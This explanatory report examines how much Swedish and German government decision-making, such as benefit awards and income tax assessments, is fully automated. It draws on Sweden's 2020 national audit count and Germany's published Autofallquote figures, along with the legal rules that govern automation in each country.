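# Measuring how much government decision-making already runs without human involvement

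## What counts as a government decision made without human involvement?

Public authorities make a very large number of binding decisions about individual people and firms, such as assessing taxes, awarding benefits, granting permits and imposing fines. Computers issue many of these decisions without any official looking at the case. The practice is decades older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. German authorities began to automate routine mass procedures in finance, welfare and personnel management in the 1960s, according to *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a survey of German law on automated decisions. The software these authorities use for decisions still mostly follows fixed rules that people wrote.

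Measuring how much government decision-making runs without human involvement requires defining what counts as a decision and when an official has taken part in one. Neither definition is obvious, and countries have chosen different ones.

### Administrative decisions

An administrative decision is a binding decision by a public authority in an individual case, such as a tax assessment, a benefit award or a permit. Section 118 of the German Fiscal Code, which LawEuro's *Second Chapter. Administrative acts* gives in English, defines it as a measure that an authority takes "to regulate an individual case in the sphere of public law" and that has a direct legal effect outside the authority. This excludes tax statutes, which apply to everyone, internal memos, which bind nobody outside the office, and leases that a ministry signs as an ordinary tenant, which fall under private law.

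The same section also covers general orders, which address a group of people. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that German lawyers treat traffic lights as general orders, along with the motorway speed limits that algorithms adjust in real time. Counting general orders would mean adding a decision every time a light turned red. It is more useful to count decisions about a particular person or firm and to group them by decision process, meaning one type of case that an authority handles by one procedure, such as parental benefit claims.

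### One claim from application to notice

Sweden pays parental benefit to parents who stay at home with a child. Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, automated the process in January 2014, and the Swedish National Audit Office describes how it works in Riksrevisionen's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), an audit of automated decision-making in central government. A claim goes through roughly these steps:

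1. The parent applies, online in 99 per cent of cases in 2019 and otherwise on paper, which the agency scans into the same system. Staff may handle the paper, but nobody assesses the claim yet.
2. The software matches the claim against data about the parent, including income and membership of the Swedish social insurance scheme. If the membership is unclear, an official has to settle it.
3. The software checks whether the parent has a right to the benefit for this particular child, and whether another benefit already covers the same period. An official takes over if, for instance, the parents claim "double days", on which both of them stay at home.
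4. The software calculates the amount. An official comes in here only if an earlier check has stopped the claim.
5. The software issues the decision and the parent receives a notice, provided that the claim has passed every check. The software never refuses a claim, even in part. If the agency cannot grant everything the parent asked for, an official makes the decision.

An official who receives a stopped claim can either decide it by hand or fix whatever stopped it, such as a missing figure, and return it to the system. If the official returns it, the system runs the checks again and issues the decision itself.

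Försäkringskassan made 3.3 million parental benefit decisions in 2019, and software made 56 per cent of them from start to finish. The automated decisions took 3.1 days on average, compared with 8.3 days for all claims. The claims passed to officials are also harder, so the gap does not show how much time automation alone saves.

Some processes start without even an application. Austria pays family allowance this way, and explanatory notes published by the Austrian Parliament call it a "no-stop" procedure. The authority already holds the data it needs, so the recipient may not have to do anything before the money arrives.

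### Full automation, partial automation and decision support

A decision is fully automated when the authority issues it without any official taking part in the case, as happens when a parental benefit claim passes every check. Engineers and managers call this straight-through processing. If an official clears up the parent's insurance status and software does the rest, the decision is partly automated.

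Decision support is software that prepares or recommends a decision that an official then makes. In Swedish housing benefit, for example, officials decide every application, but since 2025 the case system has been able to calculate a provisional amount for them and work out overlaps with other benefits, according to *En verksamhet och en ekonomi i balans* (2026), a report to the Swedish government by the benefit agency, Försäkringskassan. The agency later compares the provisional benefit with the final entitlement, and software handles about 90 per cent of those reconciliations. The level of automation can therefore differ between processes within one benefit, so a statement such as "housing benefit is automated" is unclear unless it specifies the process.

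Most of the debate is about the automated share, which is the number of fully automated decisions divided by all decisions of the kind being counted. Partly automated decisions count only in the denominator. Försäkringskassan says that for three related payments to people in labour-market programmes, about 70 per cent of cases are fully automated, about 25 per cent are partly automated and about 7 per cent are handled by hand (the total is slightly over 100 because of the agency's rounding). Someone who added the first two groups together could report 95 per cent. The government had asked the agency to report changes in its "degree of automation", but the agency told the government that it has no fixed definition of the term.

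A decision is hard to classify when an official corrects a claim and returns it to the software, which then issues the decision. A computer log might well list the decision as automated, even though an official took part. The published figure for parental benefit seems to exclude such claims, judging by Riksrevisionen's accompanying statement that officials take action in fewer than half of all cases. Other agencies may log them differently. Riksrevisionen stretched the category once, to include the Swedish Council for Higher Education, whose software only prepares admissions decisions that the universities formally make. It included the council because it considered the process equivalent to a decision process.

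### What the law means by "fully automated"

In Sweden, an automated decision is one that a machine makes without any official at the authority taking part. Riksrevisionen takes this definition from the preparatory documents for the Administrative Procedure Act, which since 2018 has expressly stated that authorities may automate decisions. Before then, the government had given six agencies specific permission to do so, and others had automated decisions without it.

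German law is more restrictive. Since its 1976 version the German Administrative Procedure Act has mentioned decisions that an authority issues "with the help of" automatic devices, which is partial automation. A separate rule on full automation, § 35a, has applied since 1 January 2017, as Ludwigs and Velling record. Under its text, which Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic devices on these conditions:

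- a legal provision permits it for that kind of decision;
- the authority has no discretion, that is, no choice between several lawful outcomes, such as whether to revoke a permit or only to issue a warning;
- the authority has no margin of appreciation, that is, no judgement of its own that the courts will review only in part, as when examiners grade a candidate.

These conditions do not match what software can do. A phrase such as "prevailing public interest" leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation, since a court can fully review the answer, yet no ordinary program can apply the phrase. Conversely, a statute may grant discretion while the facts of a case leave only one lawful outcome, and some German scholars think full automation may then be lawful. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find only a few practical examples under § 35a, chiefly the broadcasting fee notice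 and motor vehicle registration. Separate provisions for social benefits and taxes allow full automation unless something in the case gives a reason for an official to handle it, and the tax offices have used theirs on a large scale.

Under a companion rule, an authority that uses automatic devices must still consider facts that a person reports and that the automatic procedure would not have found. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a German state parliament, received a bill to put both rules into state law in the same words. Bavaria's 2022 digital act drops the ban on discretion and instead calls on authorities to check their decision algorithms regularly and keep non-digital advice and hearings available.

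Austria has had the strictest rule for ordinary administrative procedure, requiring a human to approve each decision. Under this rule, the automated share is zero by definition, even if the official only confirms the software's output. In 2026, a draft law to create a legal basis for full automation was before the Austrian Parliament.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people against decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. The most important exception for public authorities applies when a law authorises such decisions and contains safeguards. Among the officials whom the Swedish auditors interviewed in 2020, it was still an open question whether Sweden's general permission is enough of a safeguard.

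On a plain reading, "solely" in Article 22 means that no human took part. The European Court of Justice read it more broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a private German company that calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and sells the score to banks. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision when it largely determines the bank's refusal, even if a bank employee makes the final decision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report an objection that this broader test may protect people less, because it is hard to prove how much a human's judgement weighed, whereas one can establish whether a human intervened. The case did not involve a public authority. If the same reasoning applies to one, a decision that Swedish statistics list as manual because an official made it could be "solely" automated under Article 22.

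### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

None of these definitions depends on the kind of software. A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote. The parental benefit system, for example, pays if the parent is insured, has a right to benefit for the child and draws no other benefit for the same days. The same claim always gives the same result, and a lawyer can trace that result to a provision. Riksrevisionen found that none of the agencies in its survey used AI to make decisions in 2019.

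A learned model gets its criteria from data. Since 2017, the German Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used speech samples from asylum seekers to help determine where they come from. The software compares a sample with patterns extracted from earlier recordings, and nobody wrote rules linking particular vowels to regions. Its estimate can be wrong for a particular speaker, and the office uses it to support decisions.

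An AI agent is different again because it chooses its own steps towards a goal. Given an incomplete benefit claim, an agent might ask the employer for a payslip, check a register, decide that the information is good enough, and draft the award. A rule-based system can only stop such a claim and pass it to an official. Agents could therefore raise the automated share by handling the cases that fixed rules leave to officials. They would also make automated decisions harder to count, because the procedure would vary from case to case.

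The kinds can occur together. A risk management system sorts cases into those that software decides and those that go to an official. The sorting may use written rules or a learned model, but the decisions themselves follow fixed rules either way. Riksrevisionen points out that some researchers define AI so broadly that it includes ordinary programmed automation with no learning. Under that definition, a figure for "AI in government" may consist largely of software from the 1980s.

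### The people behind the software, and why anyone counts

"Without human involvement" refers only to the individual case, because people still design the system that decides it. Legislators write the conditions for parental benefit, and staff at Försäkringskassan turn them into code and decide which irregularities should stop a claim. Swedish agencies named the skill of turning rules into code as critical to getting automated decisions right. The German federal government wants to do some of this work while laws are being drafted. Its programme, printed as Deutscher Bundestag's *Modernisierungsagenda*, proposes to publish executable code alongside new statutes, with only the text legally binding. How far such work can go depends on the law as much as on the technology. A 2026 inspectorate report on Swedish social insurance, summarised in Försäkringskassan's *Automatisering och AI i socialförsäkringen*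 (2026), lists the design of the benefit rules among the limits on further automation, along with a shortage of reliable digital data and the upkeep of existing IT systems.

Governments have mostly counted automated decisions because they were interested in costs. Administrative costs fell in all three processes that Riksrevisionen examined (parental benefit, personal income tax and driving licence permits), but the auditors could establish that automation was the cause only for parental benefit. Another reason to count these decisions is to check their legality. In Germany, a decision that software issues without the required legal basis is unlawful, though usually not void, and looking for such decisions requires knowing which ones software issued alone.

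Another reason is error. Automation applies the same checks to every claim, which the Swedish auditors credit with making treatment more equal. But it also repeats any fault in the code in every claim the fault affects, and the auditors found that the agencies did little to check afterwards whether their fully automated decisions had been correct. The last reason, which auditors have given much less attention, is control over the state. An official who handles a case can question an instruction or refuse to carry it out, and fewer people might be able to do so as the automated share rises.

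## What did Sweden find when it counted automated decisions across its agencies?

Until 2020, nobody in Sweden knew how many decisions government agencies had automated, or which agencies had done so. Riksrevisionen, the national audit office, found no existing list when it examined the practice, so it compiled one. It found that 13 agencies had issued about 121 million fully automated decisions in 2019, roughly 82 per cent of all the decisions those agencies made about people and companies.

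### How the auditors counted

The auditors started from Statistics Sweden's register of administrative agencies and picked out about 70 that seemed to handle enough cases for automation to be possible. They searched these agencies' annual reports, websites and budget documents for signs of automated decisions, which narrowed the list to 20. They then asked the 20 directly, and 14 said they made automated decisions about people or companies in 2019. All of the 14 except the National Archives answered the questionnaire that followed.

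The 13 agencies that answered include the authorities for tax, customs, social insurance, pensions, student aid, migration and road transport. Each listed the decision processes in which software makes at least some of the decisions. The figures leave out decisions such as hiring staff and awarding contracts, which are not counted as decisions about private individuals or companies.

The auditors also asked how costs and staffing had changed over ten years, but did not use the answers because they were too uncertain and too hard to compare between agencies and years. Ten agencies said that automation had saved money and nine said that they had been able to reduce staff, but the only detailed cost figures come from three case studies.

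### Three ratios from one survey

The agencies made just under 148 million decisions in 2019. Of these, 137 million belonged to the 112 processes with automated decision-making, and 121 million were fully automated. One can divide these numbers in three ways:

- 121 million out of 148 million is about 82 per cent. This is the automated share: in roughly four out of five decisions at these agencies, no official took part.
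- 137 million out of 148 million is about 93 per cent. This measures how much of the caseload belongs to processes where software makes some of the decisions. A parental benefit claim that an official decides by hand counts towards the 93 per cent, because software decides other claims of the same kind.
- 121 million out of 137 million is about 88 per cent. This is how often software finishes the case in the processes where an agency has put it to work.

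Officials at these agencies took part in the remaining 27 million decisions. About 16 million of those were in processes that also had automated decisions, and 11 million were in processes that had none. So most of the decisions involving officials were ones that the software in a partly automated process did not finish.

Riksrevisionen also reports an average automated share of 69 per cent for the 112 processes, and concludes that officials decide almost a third of all cases. But according to the other figures, officials decided only about 12 per cent of the cases in those processes. The 69 per cent is probably an average of 112 separate shares, in which a process with a few thousand cases counts as much as income tax. For example, if software decides 95 per cent of a million cases in one process and 43 per cent of 10,000 cases in another, the average of the two shares is 69 per cent, but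 software decides about 94 per cent of all the cases.

The share of decisions made by software varied widely between processes, from less than 20 per cent in several to 100 per cent in others. Three agencies, Försäkringskassan, the Tax Agency and the Transport Agency, made 80 per cent of the automated decisions, in 46 processes. They averaged about 2.1 million automated decisions per process, compared with fewer than 400,000 at the other ten agencies. A change in one large process could therefore change the national figure more than automating a dozen small ones.

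### What the count leaves out

The total of 148 million is an estimate. Agencies do not normally add up all their decisions, and the auditors warn that the total is somewhat uncertain but give no margin of error.

A larger problem is that the total covers only agencies that already automate decisions. The Police Authority, for example, is not among the 13, so its decisions are not counted in the 121 million automated decisions or the 148 million total. If the rest of central government made another 13 million decisions, all with an official involved, the automated share would fall to 75 per cent. With about 94 million, it would fall to half. Nobody has counted those decisions, so the 82 per cent figure applies only to the 13 agencies.

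The auditors may also have missed some agencies that automate decisions, since they found candidates mainly through what agencies publish about themselves. The count does not include municipalities, whose right to automate decisions was still unclear at the time.

The count includes the admissions decisions that the Swedish Council for Higher Education only prepares. A strict count would exclude them from both totals, but the published figures do not show how many there are.

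The number of decisions also depends on how people apply. Försäkringskassan made 2.6 million parental benefit decisions in 2014 and 3.3 million in 2019, partly because parents needed more benefit and partly because they changed how they claimed it. Problems like this affect most comparisons of automated shares, not only Swedish ones.

### Growth since the 1970s

The Transport Agency reported the oldest automated processes, four from the 1970s. Most of the others date from after 2000:

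| Period | Newly automated processes |
|---|---|
| 1970s | 4 |
| 1980s | 3 |
| 1990s | 6 |
| 2000–2009 | 50 |
| 2010–2019 | 47 |
| Year unknown | 2 |

Agencies tended to automate their largest routine tasks first and then move on to smaller ones, so the earliest processes generally handle more decisions each than the later ones. The table lists few processes from before 2000, but this doesn't mean that automated decisions were rare then. The table also leaves out processes that agencies had closed by 2019, such as one at the Environmental Protection Agency.

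The year an agency automated a process is also a poor guide to how many of its decisions software makes. In parental benefit, the automated share was 28 per cent in 2014, the first year, and 56 per cent in 2019. Nearly all the agencies planned to automate more processes. The main obstacles they named were rules that were too complex or did not support further automation. Several also mentioned old IT systems, a lack of resources, and processes with too few cases to be worth the effort.

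### The 2018 rule

Most of this growth took place before the 2018 Administrative Procedure Act gave agencies general permission to automate decisions. The three large agencies already had special provisions allowing them to do so. Since the Act, agencies have not needed such a provision, at least in principle.

The Swedish rule does not remove every legal obstacle to automation. For example, when the Tax Agency reconsiders a tax assessment, an ordinance requires the new decision to state who made it. The agency thinks software could handle some of these reconsiderations, but the requirement to name an official prevents this.

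The Transport Agency believed that it had no authority to refuse applications automatically until the 2018 rule provided it. Two years later, its software still did not refuse anyone a learner's permit, because reprogramming the system takes time and money that the department said it did not have.

### How agencies used AI

All 13 agencies use rule-based systems for their automated decisions. Six used AI in 2019, though not to make decisions. Three of these, the Public Employment Service, the Tax Agency and the Council for Higher Education, used it within an automated decision process to select cases for checks or manual handling, or to sort incoming information.

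The Tax Agency's use shows how limited this role was. People who file their tax return online can add free-text comments, which a rule-based system cannot interpret. An algorithm sorts the comments by subject and sends each one to an official with the right expertise. An official always looks at the result, so the algorithm affects who handles the return but not what the person pays.

One of the 13 agencies, which Riksrevisionen does not name, said it uses profiling, meaning automated assessment of a person's characteristics, both to make decisions and to select cases for checks. This is compatible with the finding on AI, because profiling does not require a learned model. But it means that "rule-based" can cover more than checking whether someone meets the conditions in a statute.

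The auditors cite Swedish research in which only 20 per cent of citizens knew that public authorities make automated decisions. Seven of the 13 agencies told people that they made automated decisions. Some of the six that did not pointed out that no law required it.

### Parental benefit, income tax and learner's permits

The auditors studied one process at each of the three large agencies. Their third case was the learner's permit, which a person in Sweden needs before training for a driving licence.

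| | Parental benefit | Personal income tax | Learner's permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated since | January 2014 | Probably the 1980s | January 2010 |
| Decisions in 2019 | 3.3 million | 6.7 million | 353,000 |
| Automated share in 2019 | 56% | 89.7% (includes sole traders) | 56% |
| Change in administrative costs | −23% (2013–2019) | About −50% (2012–2019) | −9% (2011–2019) |
| Average processing time in 2019 | 8.3 days | Not measured | 21 days (cars and motorcycles) |

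The case studies explain how automation works in some important processes, but those processes together produced about 8 million of the country's 121 million automated decisions, or 7 per cent.

Income tax has the highest share of automated decisions, and one reason may be that the Tax Agency already has most of the information it needs. Employers, banks and lenders report it directly, and the agency fills it in before sending the taxpayer the return. Many people only have to approve it. A return goes to an official if it contains a free-text comment or an error the system cannot handle, or if the agency's risk-based selection picks it out. By the agency's estimate, mistakes such as wrong sums are five times as common on paper as online, because the online form blocks many of them. The share of people filing online rose from 69 per cent in 2014 to 83 per cent in 2019, and the automated share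 rose from 86.9 per cent in 2015 to 89.7 per cent in 2019.

The software for learner's permits checks each application against the road traffic register and police registers of suspects and convictions. It grants a permit if it finds nothing unusual, dismisses applications that remain incomplete, and sends the rest to an official. Some applications go to an official because the applicant declared a medical condition, even though the condition is no reason to refuse a permit. The auditors thought the agency could automate more of these cases. The automated share had stayed above 50 per cent since 2012, and the agency's internal target for all its driving licence work was only 50 per cent.

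Costs fell most at the Tax Agency, where automation explains the fall least. The agency halved its spending on personal returns, from 1.3 billion to 650 million kronor, about three decades after automating them. It had also moved staff to company returns and changed its internal accounting, and the auditors could not find out how much each of these contributed. For learner's permits, the auditors had no comparable figures from before 2010, when county administrative boards did the work. For parental benefit, they could compare costs with the year before automation. Costs fell by 23 per cent, close to the 19 per cent fall in the number of officials, and the cost per decision fell from 269 to 197 kronor.

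Processing times are harder to interpret. The share of parents who received a decision within 30 days rose from 88 per cent in 2013 to 94 per cent in 2014, when automation began. The automated share then doubled, but the average time rose from 6.7 days in 2015 to 8.3 days in 2019, when new guidance on calculating parents' income slowed the work. For learner's permits, the 21-day processing time includes the wait for an optician's certificate, but the agency decides simple applications on the day they become complete.

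### What officials do in the remaining cases

The other 44 per cent of parental benefit decisions involve an official, but Försäkringskassan's officials are supposed to carry out only the step that the system assigns, rather than consider the whole claim. If they suspect another error, they are expected to leave it and trust the system to stop the claim again. This applies even to common errors that the system does not check for, because the agency weighed those risks when it designed the system. Some officials find it hard to trust the software and repeat its work anyway.

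The Tax Agency likewise expects officials to deal only with the points that the system raises. An automated share of 56 per cent can therefore understate how much the software determines, because a claim counts as manual even if the official settled only one question and the system settled the rest. How much officials decide themselves affects whether they act as a check on the people who design the system.

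Agencies can also come to depend on the software. The Transport Agency had about 70 full-time staff for learner's permits throughout the period, while the number of cases rose by 32 per cent. It told the auditors it had too few officials to process the applications by hand. When the system developed performance problems in spring 2019, more cases went to officials and long queues formed.

### How the agencies looked for errors

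Twelve of the 13 agencies had discovered wrong decisions in their automated processes. They most often blamed unintentional mistakes by applicants, followed by mistakes by staff in handling cases or using the system. Ten agencies said they checked random samples of past decisions, seven said they checked samples chosen by risk, and two did neither.

The three case studies gave a less reassuring picture. None of the agencies had found a programming error in the process that the auditors examined, but none was looking very hard at its fully automated decisions either:

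- Försäkringskassan removed automated decisions from its regular internal checks after June 2020, in order to concentrate on errors by officials. It planned separate checks for the automated ones but had not introduced them by October that year.
- The Tax Agency checks a small random sample of tax decisions each year to estimate how much tax it gets wrong. The sample leaves out returns that taxpayers approve without changes, all of which software decides.
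- The Transport Agency stopped sampling fully automated permits in 2018, saying that it had never found an error in them. It now investigates if an official or someone outside the agency suspects a mistake.

All three agencies relied mainly on testing their IT systems. Testing can show that the software applies its rules as intended, but not that the information it receives is true. This is the main weakness in parental benefit. Försäkringskassan had known for years that parents sometimes receive the benefit for days they worked. When it examined 1,000 random cases in 2016, it found errors in 10 per cent, affecting 2 per cent of the days paid. The sample was not limited to automated decisions, so it does not show whether software or officials let more errors through.

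Waiting for complaints is a particularly poor way to find mistakes in these systems. The software for parental benefit and learner's permits never refuses a complete application, so its mistakes will mostly be approvals it should not have given. Someone who receives money or a permit by mistake has little reason to report it.

Tax officials sometimes skipped manual checks the system had assigned them, and an internal analysis cast doubt on the credibility of the agency's controls. The figures on how often officials skipped checks are secret, so Riksrevisionen does not report them.

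### Developments since the audit

The government agreed only in part that agencies needed more guidance on automated decisions when it replied to the audit in February 2021, according to Konstitutionsutskottet's *Riksrevisionens rapport om automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2021), a report by the parliament's Committee on the Constitution. The auditors had wanted the government to commission this guidance from the Agency for Digital Government. The government thought the agency could judge for itself what support to offer, and it considered the matter closed. The committee said it expected the government to keep following the agencies' work, but neither body proposed a regular count of automated decisions.

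Riksrevisionen (2025) followed up on its earlier audits and found that the three agencies had done little to check their automated decisions. The Tax Agency and the Transport Agency had not increased their checks, while Försäkringskassan said it was still developing its own. The Transport Agency had slightly raised the share of learner's permit decisions that it automates, but the auditors give no new figure.

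Nobody appears to have repeated the national count, so the 2019 figures remain the most recent. Newer Swedish figures cover individual processes, such as Försäkringskassan's 2026 figures for payments to people in labour-market programmes. The Social Insurance Inspectorate told the auditors in 2020 that it had never done a general review of automated decisions, but it decided to start one in 2024. According to Försäkringskassan (2026), the review was meant to add to knowledge about the conditions for digitalisation in social insurance.

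The finding on AI is probably more out of date than the rest. Birath (2024), in *Är myndigheterna rustade för AI-transformationen?*, a survey for the trade union Akavia, found that just over half of Sweden's largest agencies used AI and that the others planned to. The survey counted agencies, not decisions, so an agency that used AI only for internal work counted the same as one that used it to handle cases. *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, Försäkringskassan's 2026 report to the government, lists greater use of AI among the principles for the agency's future development. Only a new survey of decision processes could establish whether any Swedish agency now lets a learned model make decisions on its own.

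## How many German income tax assessments are issued without an official?

German tax offices issued 16.7 per cent of their income tax assessments in 2024 without any official working on the case. The tax administration calls this share the Autofallquote, or "automatic case rate". In Sweden, software alone decided almost 90 per cent of personal income tax cases in 2019.

### The legal route

An income tax assessment is the decision that sets how much income tax a person owes for a year. Two provisions of the Fiscal Code, the German statute on tax procedure, allow software to issue an assessment without an official. § 155(4) permits the automated decision, and § 88(5) regulates the risk management system that selects the cases.

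A 2016 law to modernise tax procedure introduced § 155(4). As Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain, the provision lets a tax office make, correct, amend or cancel an assessment entirely by automated means, using the information it already has and what the taxpayer has declared, unless something in the case gives a reason for an official to deal with it. The three German codes on administrative procedure traditionally develop in parallel, so the legislature extended the idea to the other two. This extension produced § 35a, the general rule on full automation.

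Unlike § 35a, the tax rule itself gives the legal permission, so tax offices need no further provision. But it covers only assessments and the crediting of tax already paid. A tax office's answer to a request to pay late, for instance, is a separate decision that the rule does not cover.

§ 88(5) lets the authorities use an automated system to judge which returns need further investigation, on four conditions:

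- The system must select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full.
- Officials must examine whatever the system flags.
- Officials must be able to select cases for full examination themselves.
- The authorities must regularly check whether the system achieves its purpose.

The Code does not define how many random cases are enough. The number matters because officials who examined only flagged returns would learn very little about the errors the risk rules miss.

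§ 88(5) also forbids the authorities from publishing details of the system if this could endanger equal and lawful taxation. If people knew that the software accepted donations up to a certain amount without question, some would claim just under that amount. Because of this secrecy, outsiders can find out how many returns pass the system but not what it checks.

### One return that passes and one that does not

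Suppose an employee files a return online and claims the cost of travelling to work, as she did the year before. The software compares her entries with the data the tax office holds, and her salary matches the figure her employer reported. The risk rules flag nothing, and the random selection doesn't pick her return. The software then calculates the tax and issues the assessment, and the case counts towards the Autofallquote.

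A colleague files almost the same return but also deducts the cost of a home office. She knows the tax office may disagree, so she explains her reasons in a free-text field meant for anything the taxpayer thinks an official should look at. Under the Fiscal Code, an entry there is a reason for an official to handle the case, even if the risk rules have flagged nothing. An official reads the explanation and decides whether to accept the deduction. The software still calculates the tax and produces the notice, but the case no longer counts as automatic.

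An official can also become involved because the system has flagged an item, random selection has picked the return, or the official wants to see it. The official may have only a little work to do. According to the Thüringer Finanzministerium's *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025*, the annual report on tax offices in the state of Thuringia, the system is meant either to let software finish a return or to limit the official's work to particular points.

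Like the Swedish figure for parental benefit, the Autofallquote therefore understates how much of the work software does. Berlin's finance department says its tax offices are now so automated that no change in the law produces cases staff have to process entirely by hand. Yet officials took part in about three quarters of Berlin's income tax cases in 2024.

### The national figures

The federal government gave the national rate in October 2025, in answer to questions from members of parliament for the Left party. Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), which contains the answer, also gives the share of income tax returns that people filed electronically:

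| Year | Autofallquote | Returns filed electronically |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.9% | 76.6% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 78.8% |
| 2024 | 16.7% | 81.1% |

An electronically filed return reaches the tax office as data, but an official may still have to examine it. Even if every automated assessment in 2024 started with an electronic return, officials took part in roughly four out of five assessments of electronic returns. Using electronic filing to measure automated decisions would therefore overstate them almost fivefold. The gap may be larger for other taxes. Companies filed 97 per cent of corporation tax returns electronically in 2024, but the Autofallquote covers only income tax, so it does not measure how many of those returns software decided.

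The Autofallquote rose by 3.8 percentage points in two years, possibly because tax offices received better data from employers and insurers, more people filed simple returns, or the authorities relaxed the risk rules. The federal government could not easily tell these apart because the states do not report the causes of changes along with their statistics, as it explained in an earlier answer on the same subject, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2022* (2023). Better data would give the software more to check a return against, while looser rules would mean that it checks less.

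The national series is short because the members asked only about 2022 to 2024. The 2023 answer gives figures on staff, audits and prosecutions but no Autofallquote, and the 2025 answer came too early to include that year. The members also asked whether the government would start publishing such figures regularly, and it said it had no plans to.

Automation has not yet greatly reduced staffing in the tax offices, which fell by less than one per cent, from the equivalent of 97,603 full-time staff in 2022 to 96,901 in 2024. The number of IT staff in the state tax administrations grew from 3,400 in 2015 to 4,785 in 2024. The tax offices also had nearly 6,900 unfilled posts in 2024, so automation may be making up for officials they cannot recruit.

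### Berlin and Thuringia

Some of the missing years are available for individual states. Berlin published its rate for every year since 2016, and for each tax office, when a member of the state parliament asked for it. The figures appear in Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025). The table shows the rate for the whole city and for two of its offices:

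| Year | Berlin | Zehlendorf | Marzahn-Hellersdorf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.4% | 2.7% | 7.8% |
| 2017 | 7.5% | 4.9% | 12.9% |
| 2018 | 11.0% | 7.8% | 16.6% |
| 2019 | 12.4% | 8.5% | 18.1% |
| 2020 | 14.8% | 10.2% | 21.4% |
| 2021 | 17.3% | 13.3% | 24.2% |
| 2022 | 20.2% | 16.4% | 27.0% |
| 2023 | 21.4% | 16.7% | 28.1% |
| 2024 | 25.3% | 19.8% | 32.9% |

Software was evidently issuing some assessments on its own in 2016, the year before the new rules on full automation applied. The share issued this way has risen every year since, and from 2022 to 2024 it was seven to nine percentage points above the national figure.

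The differences between offices are more likely to come from their taxpayers than from the software, because Berlin installs each new component in all its offices at about the same time. Software can compare the return of an employee with one salary with the employer's data, but a landlord or a shop owner declares income and costs that nobody else has reported. An office called Berlin International, which first appears in the figures in 2024, automated only 0.3 per cent of its cases.

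Thuringia's figures for 2025 support this explanation, since they separate employees from other taxpayers:

- Software alone assessed 202,156 employee cases, which the ministry gives as about 38 per cent.
- It assessed 31,230 cases of business owners, the self-employed, farmers and landlords, which the ministry gives as 12 per cent.

Automated cases in the two groups together make up about 28 per cent of the 822,377 income tax cases that the tax offices assessed that year. Dividing the automated cases in each group by its published total gives 37 and 11 per cent, slightly less than the ministry's percentages. The ministry probably used a somewhat smaller total, but the report does not explain the difference.

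Thuringia's automated share is well above the latest national figure, but the ministry calls its rate of electronic filing, 79.5 per cent for the 2024 tax year, middling among the states. A high automated share does not guarantee quick decisions. Employees in Thuringia waited an average of 41.4 days for an assessment in 2025, 5.9 days longer than the year before. The ministry blames the increase on changes to filing deadlines, which made returns arrive in waves.

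In Baden-Württemberg, a much larger state, software alone handled 18 per cent of cases in 2025. The mix of taxpayers probably explains only part of the gap with Thuringia. If Baden-Württemberg automated the same share of each group as Thuringia, employees would have to make up less than a quarter of its cases for its overall rate to be as low as 18 per cent. In Thuringia they make up about two thirds. Employees in Baden-Württemberg may have more complicated returns, or the two states may count differently, but the published figures are not detailed enough to tell.

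### The 18 per cent that was not AI

The Baden-Württemberg figure became public because of a mistake about AI. Danyal Bayaz, the state's finance minister, spoke at a university in Karlsruhe on 17 November 2025. According to a group of Social Democrats in the state parliament, he said that AI systems already processed 18 per cent of income tax returns automatically. The group asked the government which AI software it was using, on what legal basis, and whether taxpayers knew.

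The ministry replied in January 2026, in a letter that Bayaz signed. Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026) contains the exchange. The ministry wrote that no AI processed income tax returns in the state or triggered the automated processing of a case. It said the 18 per cent was the Autofallquote, the share of cases in which the risk management system had found no reason to involve an official. Tax offices used AI for research, managing knowledge, and summarising or translating public information.

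The members had also asked about 2022 to 2024, but the ministry gave a figure only for 2025. The minister had already used that figure in mid-November, so it may not cover the whole year.

With the correction, the 18 per cent is an Autofallquote and belongs to a slow rise that began, at least in Berlin, before the current AI boom. It does not show that a German state handed a large legal task to learned models within a few years. However, the ministry's answer covers only Baden-Württemberg at the time of writing. A tax administration could introduce a learned model to decide which returns an official sees, and the Autofallquote would not show the change.

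The members also asked whether taxpayers could refuse automated processing. The ministry answered that the law does not provide for consent, because the tax office processes the data to carry out a public task. The tax offices' websites have general information about automated processing. When asked whether taxpayers could have a person step in, the ministry said only that their rights, such as access to their data and the right to object, were protected. In practice, taxpayers can bring in an official more simply by using the free-text field.

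### Why state figures are scarce

Under Article 108(2) of the German constitution, the states assess taxes. Every year they send statistics to the federal finance ministry, which adds them up and publishes only the totals. It says it may not release a state's figures without that state's consent. So the federal government holds the 16 state rates behind the national Autofallquote, but readers can get them only from the states.

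Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit (2022), a tax justice campaign group, criticised this arrangement in a study of the tax administration and wrote that no state regularly published its own statistics. The last figures comparable across states came from a Green party inquiry covering 2005 to 2009. In those figures, Lower Saxony had 30 tax employees for every 10,000 residents, while Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg had 12. The group suspected that some states underfunded their tax offices to attract business.

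A similar suspicion could arise about automation. A state with too few officials might have a high Autofallquote because its data are good or because its tax offices cannot examine any more returns. Telling which would require figures from every state and the results of the random samples. Berlin, Thuringia and Baden-Württemberg show that a state can choose to publish its rate.

The rate is also missing from the targets that the federal government and the states agree on. They set 153 target values for 2025 in eight areas of work, and those for income tax cover how long tax offices take to process a return and what share of returns they finish. The government listed these targets state by state in the same answer in which it withheld each state's Autofallquote. The targets may still encourage automation indirectly, since a tax office can finish more returns on time if fewer of them need an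 official. Individual states may also have internal targets.

### Who writes the software and the risk rules

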